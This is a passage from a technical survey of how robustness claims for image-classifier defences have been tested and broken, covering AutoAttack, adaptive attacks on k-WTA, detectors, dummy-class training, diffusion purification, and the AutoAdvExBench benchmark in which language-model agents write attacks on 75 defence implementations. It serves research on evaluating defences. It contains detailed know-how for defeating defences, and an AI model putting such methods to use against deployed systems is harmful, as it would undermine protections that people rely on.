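The third component is FAB, a minimum-distance attack from Croce and Hein's (2019) *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It resembles DeepFool, which treats the network as linear and repeatedly steps to the nearest estimated boundary. DeepFool's steps do not take into account the distance from the original image, so it often moves further away than necessary. FAB biases its steps towards the original.

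At each step it finds the nearest estimated boundary and computes two points on it, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two. The second point's weight is d / (d + d₀), up to a fixed maximum, where d is the current image's distance to the boundary and d₀ is the original's.

For example, suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the current one is at (3, 3), and the estimated boundary is the vertical line where the first value equals 4. The boundary point closest to the current image is (4, 3), at a distance of 1, and the one closest to the original is (4, 0), at a distance of 4. If the maximum allows a weight of 0.2 on (4, 0), FAB moves to (4, 2.4), which is 4.7 from the original. DeepFool would move to (4, 3), which is 5 away.

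Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and searches for the boundary again, so the perturbation tends to shrink over the run. The attack has no step size. Croce and Hein proved that multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change the attack's output, because the constant cancels in the estimated distance to a boundary, which is a difference in logits divided by the norm of that difference's gradient.

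### The four attacks in series

AutoAttack runs its components in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
3. FAB, also for 100 steps against each of those nine classes
4. Square Attack, the random search that uses only scores, for 5,000 queries

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so each attack needs to run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They left out FAB, whose images lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can stop them from fooling the classifier.

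In their test of more than 50 published networks, 13 of the 49 without randomness lost more than 10 points of their reported robust accuracy, and eight lost more than 30. The table shows the accuracy of some of these networks against each component.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
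| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Kernelised manifold mapping, MNIST | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Three of the four components failed badly on at least one network. The cross-entropy attack was ineffective against the Max-Mahalanobis network, whose largest logit is typically near 0 and the others near −200. FAB found no adversarial examples on k-Winners-Take-All, where a linear estimate of the boundary is meaningless. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable, and was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network without randomness.

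### k-Winners-Take-All

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, aiming for variety. One protects speech recognition and the others protect image classifiers. Most of the original defence papers had included an adaptive attack, a practice that was almost unknown in 2017. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results.

Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) to make a network's gradient useless. It keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, a layer with outputs 6, 3, 2.9 and 1 passes on 6, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.1, the layer passes on 6, 0, 3.1 and 0. Such jumps occur throughout the network, so the gradient at one image gives almost no information about how the network behaves on a nearby image.

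Xiao's team had tested k-WTA with gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which they called the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside, and transfer often fails for that reason alone. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended network itself.

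The attackers began with 400 steps of ordinary PGD. The loss jumped up and down, and the few adversarial examples they found seemed to be due to chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. They therefore estimated the slope over a much wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each of 100 steps. Their text describes this as a black-box estimate from finite differences, although the printed formula averages gradients. Both versions smooth out the jumps by averaging.

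At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on an ordinary k-WTA network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on one with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone leaves accuracy above 40% on a network of the same design, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all of its benefit. The attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way, but much less severely.

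### "The Odds are Odd"

The second case is a detector. Roth and colleagues assumed that noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. Their test, in a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, compares the logits of an image with its logits after the defence adds random noise δ. If y is the predicted class and i another class, the detector computes

E[z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y] + (z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ)

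and rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any i. The first term is high when noise tends to change the label. The second is high when the network is very confident in its original prediction.

Suppose the top logit for an ordinary image leads the second by 5, and noise reduces that lead to 4.5. The sum is −4.5 + 5 = 0.5. An example from the Carlini-Wagner attack lies just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise pushes it back into the true class, which then leads by 3, so the sum is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1. An example from PGD might have a lead of 20 that noise reduces to 12, which gives −12 + 20 = 8. The detector catches the Carlini-Wagner example because noise changes its class, and the PGD example because noise takes so much off its large lead.

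Roth's team had also combined PGD with expectation over transformation. This correctly averages over the noise, which makes the wrong label more stable and lowers the first term. But the attack's objective was wrong because it still pushes the network's confidence far above normal, so the defence can still detect the image from the second term.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for images whose logits seemed ordinary in every respect. They took an unaltered image x_t from another class and minimised

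‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

within the budget. The result has the confidence of a typical image of the wrong class. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of these images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attackers also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Roth's team had reported a detection rate of 71.4% at the same budget of 8/255. After the attack, the detector flagged a smaller share of adversarial images than of ordinary ones.

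### An ensemble trained to disagree

Pang and colleagues trained several networks together and averaged their probabilities. To stop one perturbation from fooling them all, they used a training loss that rewarded the networks for differing in how they spread probability over the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, they reported 48.4% accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01.

They had used many attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and a version with momentum) are closely related and tend to fail together, and each ran for only ten steps, with a step size of a tenth of the budget. Two odd results suggested to Tramèr and colleagues that the attacks had stopped too early: BIM often did better than PGD, although the two differ only in their starting points, and the ensemble seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02.

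Tripling PGD's step size cut the model's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three repetitions of the 250-step attack reduced it to 7%. For the images the model still classified correctly, the attackers switched to the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions reduced it to 0%.

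### A fixed test or a new attack each time

Croce and Hein argue that written guidelines are not enough, since even teams that tried to follow them had overestimated how robust their defences were. A fixed test removes the defender's discretion and makes results comparable across networks. Their test, AutoAttack, showed that several defences claiming record robustness were less robust than Mądry's network from 2017. They present it as a minimum requirement and say it is not the ultimate attack.

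Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence. For any attack, someone can build a fragile classifier that happens to stop it, so withstanding a list of known attacks is only a sanity check. They want defence papers to focus on attacks designed for the specific defence and to put standard attacks in an appendix.

Their other attacks support this. A defence based on error-correcting codes applied a logarithm, then a softmax, then another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the logit margin with repeated targeted attacks cut accuracy from 57% to below 5%. A complicated generative classifier computed four scores per class, but only one affected the label, so the attackers ignored the other three. Another defence rejected images that were either sensitive to noise or too far from the decision boundary.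 The attackers made a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search along the line between it and the original image to find a point that passed both tests.

The two groups tested four of the same defences, though not always with the same network. The table gives the robust accuracy each group measured on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Attack built for the defence |
|---|---|---|
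| k-WTA, with adversarial training | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.0% (budget 0.02) | 0% (budget 0.01) |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.0% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

Tramèr and colleagues write that AutoAttack succeeded only partially on two defences that they had broken completely. These figures clearly support this only for k-WTA, where ten longer runs of Square Attack later reduced accuracy to 8.0%. On the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, AutoAttack did better than the custom attack.

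When a defence is an ordinary classifier whose original evaluation was careless, AutoAttack finds most of the adversarial examples that a specialist would. It doesn't help against a detector like Roth's, because its objectives contain no term for avoiding rejection. AutoAttack is also a fixed test, so researchers can tune defences to it. After 2020, they had to do well against it to get a place on RobustBench, and two later defences show how this can go wrong.

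### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training is too strict in requiring a network to give an image and its adversarial version the same label. They gave each real class a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. In training, each image's label is split between its real class and the dummy partner, with most of the weight on the real class for ordinary images and on the dummy for adversarial ones. When the trained network predicts a dummy class, the defence reports the corresponding real class.

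With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the method, DUCAT, raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.9% to 88.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. Adversarial training normally trades one of these for the other, so a large gain in both should have prompted a closer look. Wang and colleagues had also tried a cruder version that assigned adversarial images entirely to the dummy classes. It did extremely well under 10-step PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. The version with split labels stayed accurate under AutoAttack, and they took this as a sign of real robustness.

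Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why it was not. AutoAttack treats the true class's dummy partner as a wrong class like any other. Suppose an attack changes the logits to 1.0 for "cat", 1.8 for "dummy cat" and 0.9 for "dog". AutoAttack counts this as a successful attack, but the defence then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" and classifies the image correctly. This happens often because training has made the partner the easiest class to reach.

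For DAWA, an image counts as broken only when some other class beats both partners. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for the true class y and one for its partner y′, and the attack raises both. The weight on the first is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_y′)))

and the second gets 1 − α. In the example, z_y − z_y′ is −0.8. With c = 2, close to the best value Yu and colleagues found, α is about 0.17, so most of the effort goes into lowering "dummy cat". If "cat" takes the lead again, the weight shifts back. DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, which protects it from rescaling much as the DLR loss does.

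The table combines both papers' results for three kinds of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The DAWA results are for its longer version, which takes 1,000 steps and also tries targeted attacks.

| Training | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
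| Consistency, CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| Consistency, CIFAR-100 | 25.4% | 25.7% | 14.2% |

In every row, adding dummy classes made the network less robust than the same training without them. DUCAT had therefore bought its higher ordinary accuracy with robustness, and AutoAttack had hidden the price. A shorter DAWA run of 100 steps already brought the first network down to 32.0%. (A figure caption in the DAWA paper gives 35.6% and 26.4% for the short and long attacks, which does not match its table but leads to the same conclusion.)

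The fault lay partly in the model that the evaluators gave AutoAttack to test. Wang and colleagues had kept the conversion from dummy to real classes outside the network, and counted this as an extra obstacle for attackers. But a white-box attacker knows the conversion rule and can merge each real class with its dummy by taking the larger of their two logits. Running AutoAttack on the ten merged scores would at least give it the right goal, which is to change the final predicted class.

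### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It shrinks a CIFAR image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges these copies to full size, and stacks them with the original. It also adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's inner layers as well as its last one, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the middle layers' predictions unchanged.

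A rule called CrossMax combines their predictions. For each classifier, it subtracts the highest logit from all the logits. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the classifiers, and takes the median or another middle-ranking value for each class. Suppose three classifiers give two classes the logits (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 9), and an attacker has fooled the third. A plain average gives (1, 3) and the wrong label. After the first subtraction, the logits are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). The highest value for each class is already zero, so the second subtraction changes nothing. The medians are 0 and −1, so the first class wins.

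Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. In further support of the defence, they reported that when they optimised an image against it, the changes resembled the target class instead of noise. They hypothesised that a network whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two warning signs that the original evaluation had missed. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which vanished when they fixed the random choices. They also tested the attack itself by retraining the network's final layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples.

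CrossMax was the main obstacle because the classifier that supplies the middle value for a class changes as the attack alters the image, so the gradient keeps switching from one classifier to another. The attackers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the real defence. The table gives the accuracy left after each addition, on 100 test images per dataset.

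| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Logit margin, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack with APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these techniques was new, and plain PGD with enough steps already did better than AutoAttack. The images that fooled the network sometimes resembled the target class, so the hypothesis linking this resemblance to robustness fails for this defence. ME-Net was an earlier counterexample.

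Croce and Hein, who invented AutoAttack, wrote the re-evaluation with Tramèr and Carlini, who were on the other side of the 2020 argument. They write that running AutoAttack alone "is not sufficient".

Custom attacks can be implemented incorrectly, as an earlier version of this one was. That version, produced without Croce and Hein, had reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that it had exceeded the permitted perturbation of 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change had reached almost 16/255 after two rounds and about 31/255 after four, and could have grown to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged and corrected the mistake.

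Fort, the defence's inventor, also attacked a stronger version of it within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the 13.6% in the corrected evaluation but less than half the original claim, and another attack could lower the new figure. He added that some successful attacks had changed what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain, though two images are too few to show how often this happens.

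To guard against another such error, Zhang and colleagues had their corrected PGD attack save its finished images to disk. A separate program then tested the images against the original defence and data.

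## Cleaning images with diffusion models

AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of DiffPure, the best-known purification defence of recent years. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method, which cleans each image with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried the same idea with weaker generative models. DiffPure appeared to beat the best adversarially trained networks of its day, and researchers spent more than two years working out how to attack it properly.

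### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add noise: xₜ = √α x + √(1 − α) n, where n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Run the model for many small steps (100 on CIFAR-10). Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise.
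3. Classify the result.

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 steps on the 0–255 scale, five times the usual budget of 8. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the object in the picture.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of ordinary and adversarial images more alike. They did not prove that the noise hides the perturbation, and at this level it doesn't. A change of 8/255 in every value has an L2 norm of 1.74, while the noise in the direction of that change has a standard deviation of 0.16. The noisy image therefore still contains a clear trace of the attack, and the defence depends on what the model does with it.

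The defence's main attraction was that it isn't tied to one norm, because neither the diffusion model nor the classifier trains on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, under an L2 budget of 1.0, Nie and colleagues measured 70.9% accuracy for the defence and 19.2% for a network trained on L-infinity adversarial examples. Against an attack that slightly distorts shapes, the defence scored 55.0% and the network 4.8%.

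### The original evaluation

An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to differentiate through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate value, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps on a 40-gigabyte graphics card. The system's output is also random, so the attacker has to average gradients over many runs, and each run is slow.

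Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to deal with the memory problem. The method starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient at that image, then solves an equation that runs the purification in reverse. It reconstructs each earlier image as needed and updates the gradient along the way, so it stores almost nothing.

The accuracy of the reconstruction depends on the numerical solver. Suppose a process lowers a value by 10% at each step, so 1 becomes 0.9. A reverse step that adds 10% of the current value gives 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 steps in each direction, the result is 0.37. Real solvers make much smaller errors, but a network's gradient at a slightly wrong image can be quite different from the one the attacker needs.

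Nie's team used these gradients to run AutoAttack on 512 test images, averaging them over 20 random runs at each step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 70.6% robust accuracy, about five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it had 40.9% with a ResNet-50 and 44.4% with a wider network, compared with 37.9% and 39.3% for adversarial training. BPDA was a weaker attack than AutoAttack, leaving DiffPure with 81.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

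### A shorter process with a usable gradient

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and can produce a similar image. They backpropagated through a 20-step version of the purifier, which fits in memory, then tested the altered image on the real 100-step defence.

They ran PGD for 200 steps, again with 20 random runs per step and 512 images. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. A cruder surrogate worked less well, leaving accuracy at 50.1% with ten steps and 62.9% with four. AutoAttack was also weaker than plain PGD, leaving 63.6% accuracy even with the surrogate.

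The surrogate's gradient is an approximation, so Lee and Kim also tested a deterministic version of the purifier with ten steps, few enough for exact backpropagation. Accuracy under attack was 70.5% with the adjoint method and 36.0% with the exact gradient, so about half of the apparent robustness came from errors in the adjoint method's gradient.

A second purifier, GDMP, did worse. It purifies each image four times, and at every step it pulls the image towards the input to preserve the content. Its original evaluation relied on BPDA, but in Lee and Kim's test accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA and only 24.1% under the surrogate attack. Removing the pull towards the input raised accuracy to 38.4%, presumably because that input is the attacker's image.

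On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured 38.7% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, only slightly below the original claim. They could run only 20 PGD steps, so the result is weak support for DiffPure.

Nie's team had also reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but under the new attack it lowered one such network's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats the process eight times with increasing noise, had a robust accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10, about ten points less than adversarial training on the same architecture. Their attack on it used a surrogate with three rounds instead of eight, so its true robust accuracy may be lower.

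### Exact gradients, one step at a time

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the whole computation:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save only the image after each step, along with the random noise.
2. Go to the last step, reload the image that entered it, and repeat that single step with the same noise, this time keeping all the intermediate values.
3. Backpropagate through this step and discard the intermediate values.
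4. Move to the step before it, and continue until the gradient reaches the original image.

The attacker computes every step twice, but only needs to hold one step and a list of small images in memory at a time. *DiffAttack* (2023) was an early attack that used this method. It also added a loss at the intermediate steps to push the images there away from their normal course.

BPDA's identity approximation takes much less computation, and it was good enough to break PixelDefend, whose output stays close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers on unaltered images and found that diffusion models make larger, more structured changes than blurring and JPEG compression, which change the images little.

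BPDA ignores the purifier's derivative, so it can put most of a perturbation into a pattern the purifier removes. Suppose a perturbation can contain a fine pattern that resembles noise and a coarse one that resembles part of the picture, and the purifier lets through 5% of the first and 90% of the second. At the purified image, the classifier's loss rises by 4 per unit of the fine pattern and by 1 per unit of the coarse one. BPDA follows (4, 1), which is mostly the fine pattern. The exact gradient includes the purifier's derivative, which gives (4 × 0.05, 1 × 0.9) = (0.2, 0.9). A step of length 1 raises the loss by 0.41 with BPDA and by 0.92 with the exact gradient.

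Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, classifying each image by a majority vote over ten runs. Accuracy was 72.3% under BPDA and 39.5% under an attack using exact gradients. For GDMP, the figures were 53.5% and 16.8%.

Several groups had already published attacks with checkpointed gradients, but their results disagreed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used PGD with exact gradients and reported 62.1% for DiffPure, far above Lee and Kim's result with an approximation. *ADBM* (2024), which introduced another purifier, measured 45.8%. Kassis and colleagues looked for programming errors and described several:

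- A common software library rounds the time values of the denoising steps. If the backward pass doesn't round them in the same way, it recomputes slightly different steps. On a test image, the resulting error exceeded 90% of the gradient's length after 30 steps.
- In GDMP the input also affects the result through the pull at every step. Earlier attacks left this path out of the gradient.
- One attack ran the purifier with fine steps but computed the gradient as if the steps had been twice as long.

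They found the last error by reading published code. They measured the size of the first error on a single image and inferred from the library's popularity that earlier teams had probably made it.

With corrected gradients, AutoAttack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 48.1% in only ten steps, using 128 random runs per step. This is close to Lee and Kim's earlier result with the surrogate. Under the majority vote, the exact gradient beat the surrogate by 4.3 points, or 11 of the 256 test images. So the largest single improvement came from abandoning the adjoint method and BPDA, and making the gradient exact added less.

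### When random runs disagree

Averaging gradients over random runs works if one perturbation can fool most of them. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is often not true of DiffPure. Suppose 60% of runs fail only when a particular pixel's value rises by at least 5, and 40% only when it falls by at least 5. Let r be the change in that value. If the loss is −(r − 6)² for the first group and −(r + 6)² for the second, the average loss is highest at r = 1.2, where every run is still correct. An attacker who ignores the second group moves to r = 6 and succeeds on 60% of runs.

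DiffHammer tries to find the larger group automatically. At each step it purifies the image ten times, estimates which runs a common perturbation could fool, and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it adds up the weighted gradients at the purified images and sends the total back through one representative run. This is about ten times faster than backpropagating through all ten runs, and it weakened the attack on DiffPure by only 3.5 points. When Wang and colleagues skipped the purifier's gradient altogether, as BPDA does, DiffPure's average accuracy was 27 points higher.

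DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over ten runs, was 52.7% under PGD and 42.5% under DiffHammer. These tests used a larger classifier than Lee and Kim's main tests did. DiffHammer usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

Kassis and colleagues disputed the explanation. They rebuilt DiffHammer with their own gradients and compared it with plain AutoAttack. Under a majority vote, the two attacks differed by three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and DiffHammer was clearly worse on GDMP. But when a single failure in ten runs counted as a successful attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.2% under DiffHammer and 17.2% under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues attributed this gap to chance, although 18 images is a rather large difference to explain that way.

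Their theoretical argument is also less decisive than they suggest. They describe it as a proof that attacks steer the diffusion model into producing adversarial images, but the derivation only establishes the principle behind EOT. That principle holds for any smooth random defence, including a robust one, so the evidence against DiffPure comes from the experiments.

### One run or many

A randomised defence can label the same image differently on different runs. After DiffHammer's attack, DiffPure labelled 46.3% of the test images correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Its robust accuracy therefore depends on how the evaluator counts these images.

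Suppose a defence mislabels an altered image on 20% of runs. If the test uses one run, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If the test uses ten runs and counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, the attack succeeds 89% of the time. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over ten runs and loses only when six or more are wrong, the attack succeeds 0.6% of the time.

Each rule fits a different situation. An attacker who can resubmit an image, for instance to get past a spam filter, needs only one success. An attacker with a single attempt succeeds with the one-run probability. A majority vote changes the defence and suits a defender who can spend more computation on each image. Kassis and colleagues timed the purification of a CIFAR-10 image at 5.3 seconds for one run, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128.

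The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under all these tests. The one-run tests used a smaller classifier, WideResNet-28-10, and the others used WideResNet-70-16.

| Attack | Gradient | Runs per attack step | How the runs count | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 2022 | Adjoint | 20 | One run | 70.6% |
| PGD, 2023 | 20-step surrogate | 20 | One run | 46.8% |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | Weighted, through one run | 10 | Average of ten | 42.5% |
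| DiffHammer, 2024 | Weighted, through one run | 10 | One failure in ten | 22.7% |
| AutoAttack, DiffBreak | Exact | 128 | One run | 48.1% |
| AutoAttack, DiffBreak | Exact | 10 | One failure in ten | 17.2% |
| AutoAttack, DiffBreak | Exact | 10 | Majority of ten | 39.5% |
| AutoAttack, DiffBreak | Exact | 128 | Majority of 128 | 47.7% |

The lowest figures count an image as correct only if it is labelled correctly on every run, so some of the failures are ordinary random mistakes. Even without an attack, DiffPure labelled only 76.6% of images correctly on all ten runs, although its average accuracy was 91.0%. In slides on the work, Kassis acknowledges that counting the worst of many runs understates robustness.

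The procedure in DiffBreak lowers the figure further, because it checks ten runs at every attack step and stops at the first failure. Over 100 steps, this gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances. An image that is misclassified once in 500 runs would count as broken 86% of the time, but it would almost never fool the real system. Kassis and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this fault, in which they finished the attack, purified the final image 20 times and counted it as broken if any run failed. DiffPure kept 35.2% with the same classifier, twice the 17.2% in the table, although this attack also ran for fewer steps.

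A vote over ten runs has a milder form of the same problem. An image that is misclassified in 30% of runs loses the vote about 5% of the time, so it will probably lose at least once in 100 attempts. Chance matters much less with 128 runs per vote. This may partly explain why the defence did better with 128 runs than with ten, even though the attack also had more accurate gradients.

On ImageNet at 4/255, Kassis and colleagues used 16 runs per attack step and classified each image by a vote over eight runs. With the wider network, DiffPure's accuracy was 29.7%, down from the 44.4% that Nie's team had reported. It fell to 12.1% if a single misclassification in the eight runs counted as a failure.

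### What remains of the defence

DiffPure with a large vote is still far more robust than an undefended classifier at 8/255. Its 47.7% accuracy under attack is slightly above the 44.0% of Mądry's 2017 network under AutoAttack, and well below the 73.7% of the best adversarially trained network. The vote also gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images, but classifying each image takes 128 runs of a diffusion model.

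Nie and colleagues had presented robustness to unseen attacks as an advantage of purification over adversarial training, but this claim has held up less well. Random noise mainly hides fine detail, so Kassis and colleagues built an attack that makes smooth changes. It learns a separate filter for each pixel, which mixes that pixel with its neighbours, and it limits the change with LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual similarity. Even with a majority vote, no DiffPure or GDMP classifier kept more than 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 0.4% on ImageNet. These images exceed the 8/255 limit, so they don't refute a claim of robustness within it.

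Some later purifiers have also failed within the standard budget. MimicDiffusion, from 2024, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the model. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. The guidance is a gradient, so an attack needs second derivatives to follow it, and standard software omits these by default. The original attack therefore had almost no useful information. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives, accuracy under a 128-run vote was 25.8%, lower than DiffPure's.

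Designers of new purifiers have largely accepted the criticism of the early tests. *ADBM* evaluates with PGD, checkpointed gradients and many random runs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) agrees that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models because of obfuscated gradients, and that PGD averaged over random runs is the better test. It still uses AutoAttack with full gradients to compare its purifier with adversarial training, arguing that this is fairer. Using the same attack makes results easier to compare, but it favours the purifiers if the attack is weaker against random purifiers than against ordinary networks.

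Both teams of attackers still call diffusion purification promising. Wang and colleagues want to integrate it more closely with adversarial training, since simply combining the two usually lowers robustness. Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping the purifier's random process private, but warn that this must not become another form of gradient masking. Such secrecy would also mean giving up DiffPure's original white-box claim.

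Purification remains useful against people who cannot adapt to it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies perturbations that owners add to their pictures to stop others from editing them with generative models. The owner has to choose the perturbation before publishing the picture, and anyone who downloads it can then purify it. In a further test on image classifiers, where the attack did not differentiate through the purifier, DiffPure restored much of the lost accuracy.

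Several groups have also used diffusion models as the denoiser in randomised smoothing, which gives provable guarantees of robustness. These guarantees cover only small L2 changes and take thousands of runs per image to compute, so Kassis and colleagues left such defences out of their tests.

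## Language-model agents that write the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with attacks built for each one and concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated". Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can do this work. It gives language-model agents 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers and scores the adversarial images the agents produce. An agent is a program in which a language model reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to choose its next action.

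### Choosing the defences

The team started with 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that seemed to be about adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o reduced these to 1,652 that seemed to propose defences. The team then selected 211 by hand from those with public code, leaving out most variants of adversarial training because an attack on one would usually work on the others.

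They then tried to run the code, but most of it still failed after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or came without proper instructions. That left 46 papers. Some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation, so the final count was 51 implementations.

The other 24 implementations come from a self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin wrote for Google in 2020. These are also based on published defences, but Carlini and Kurakin rewrote them to be as short and clear as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare them to the "capture the flag" puzzles that security specialists train on.

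### What counts as a break

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the code, a correct function for running the defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The agent has to return altered versions of the images. It has broken the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals, so a defence that starts at 90% is broken below 45%.

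The score depends only on the finished images, which a separate program can check. Such a check would catch some mistakes that human attackers have made. For example, the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded its budget.

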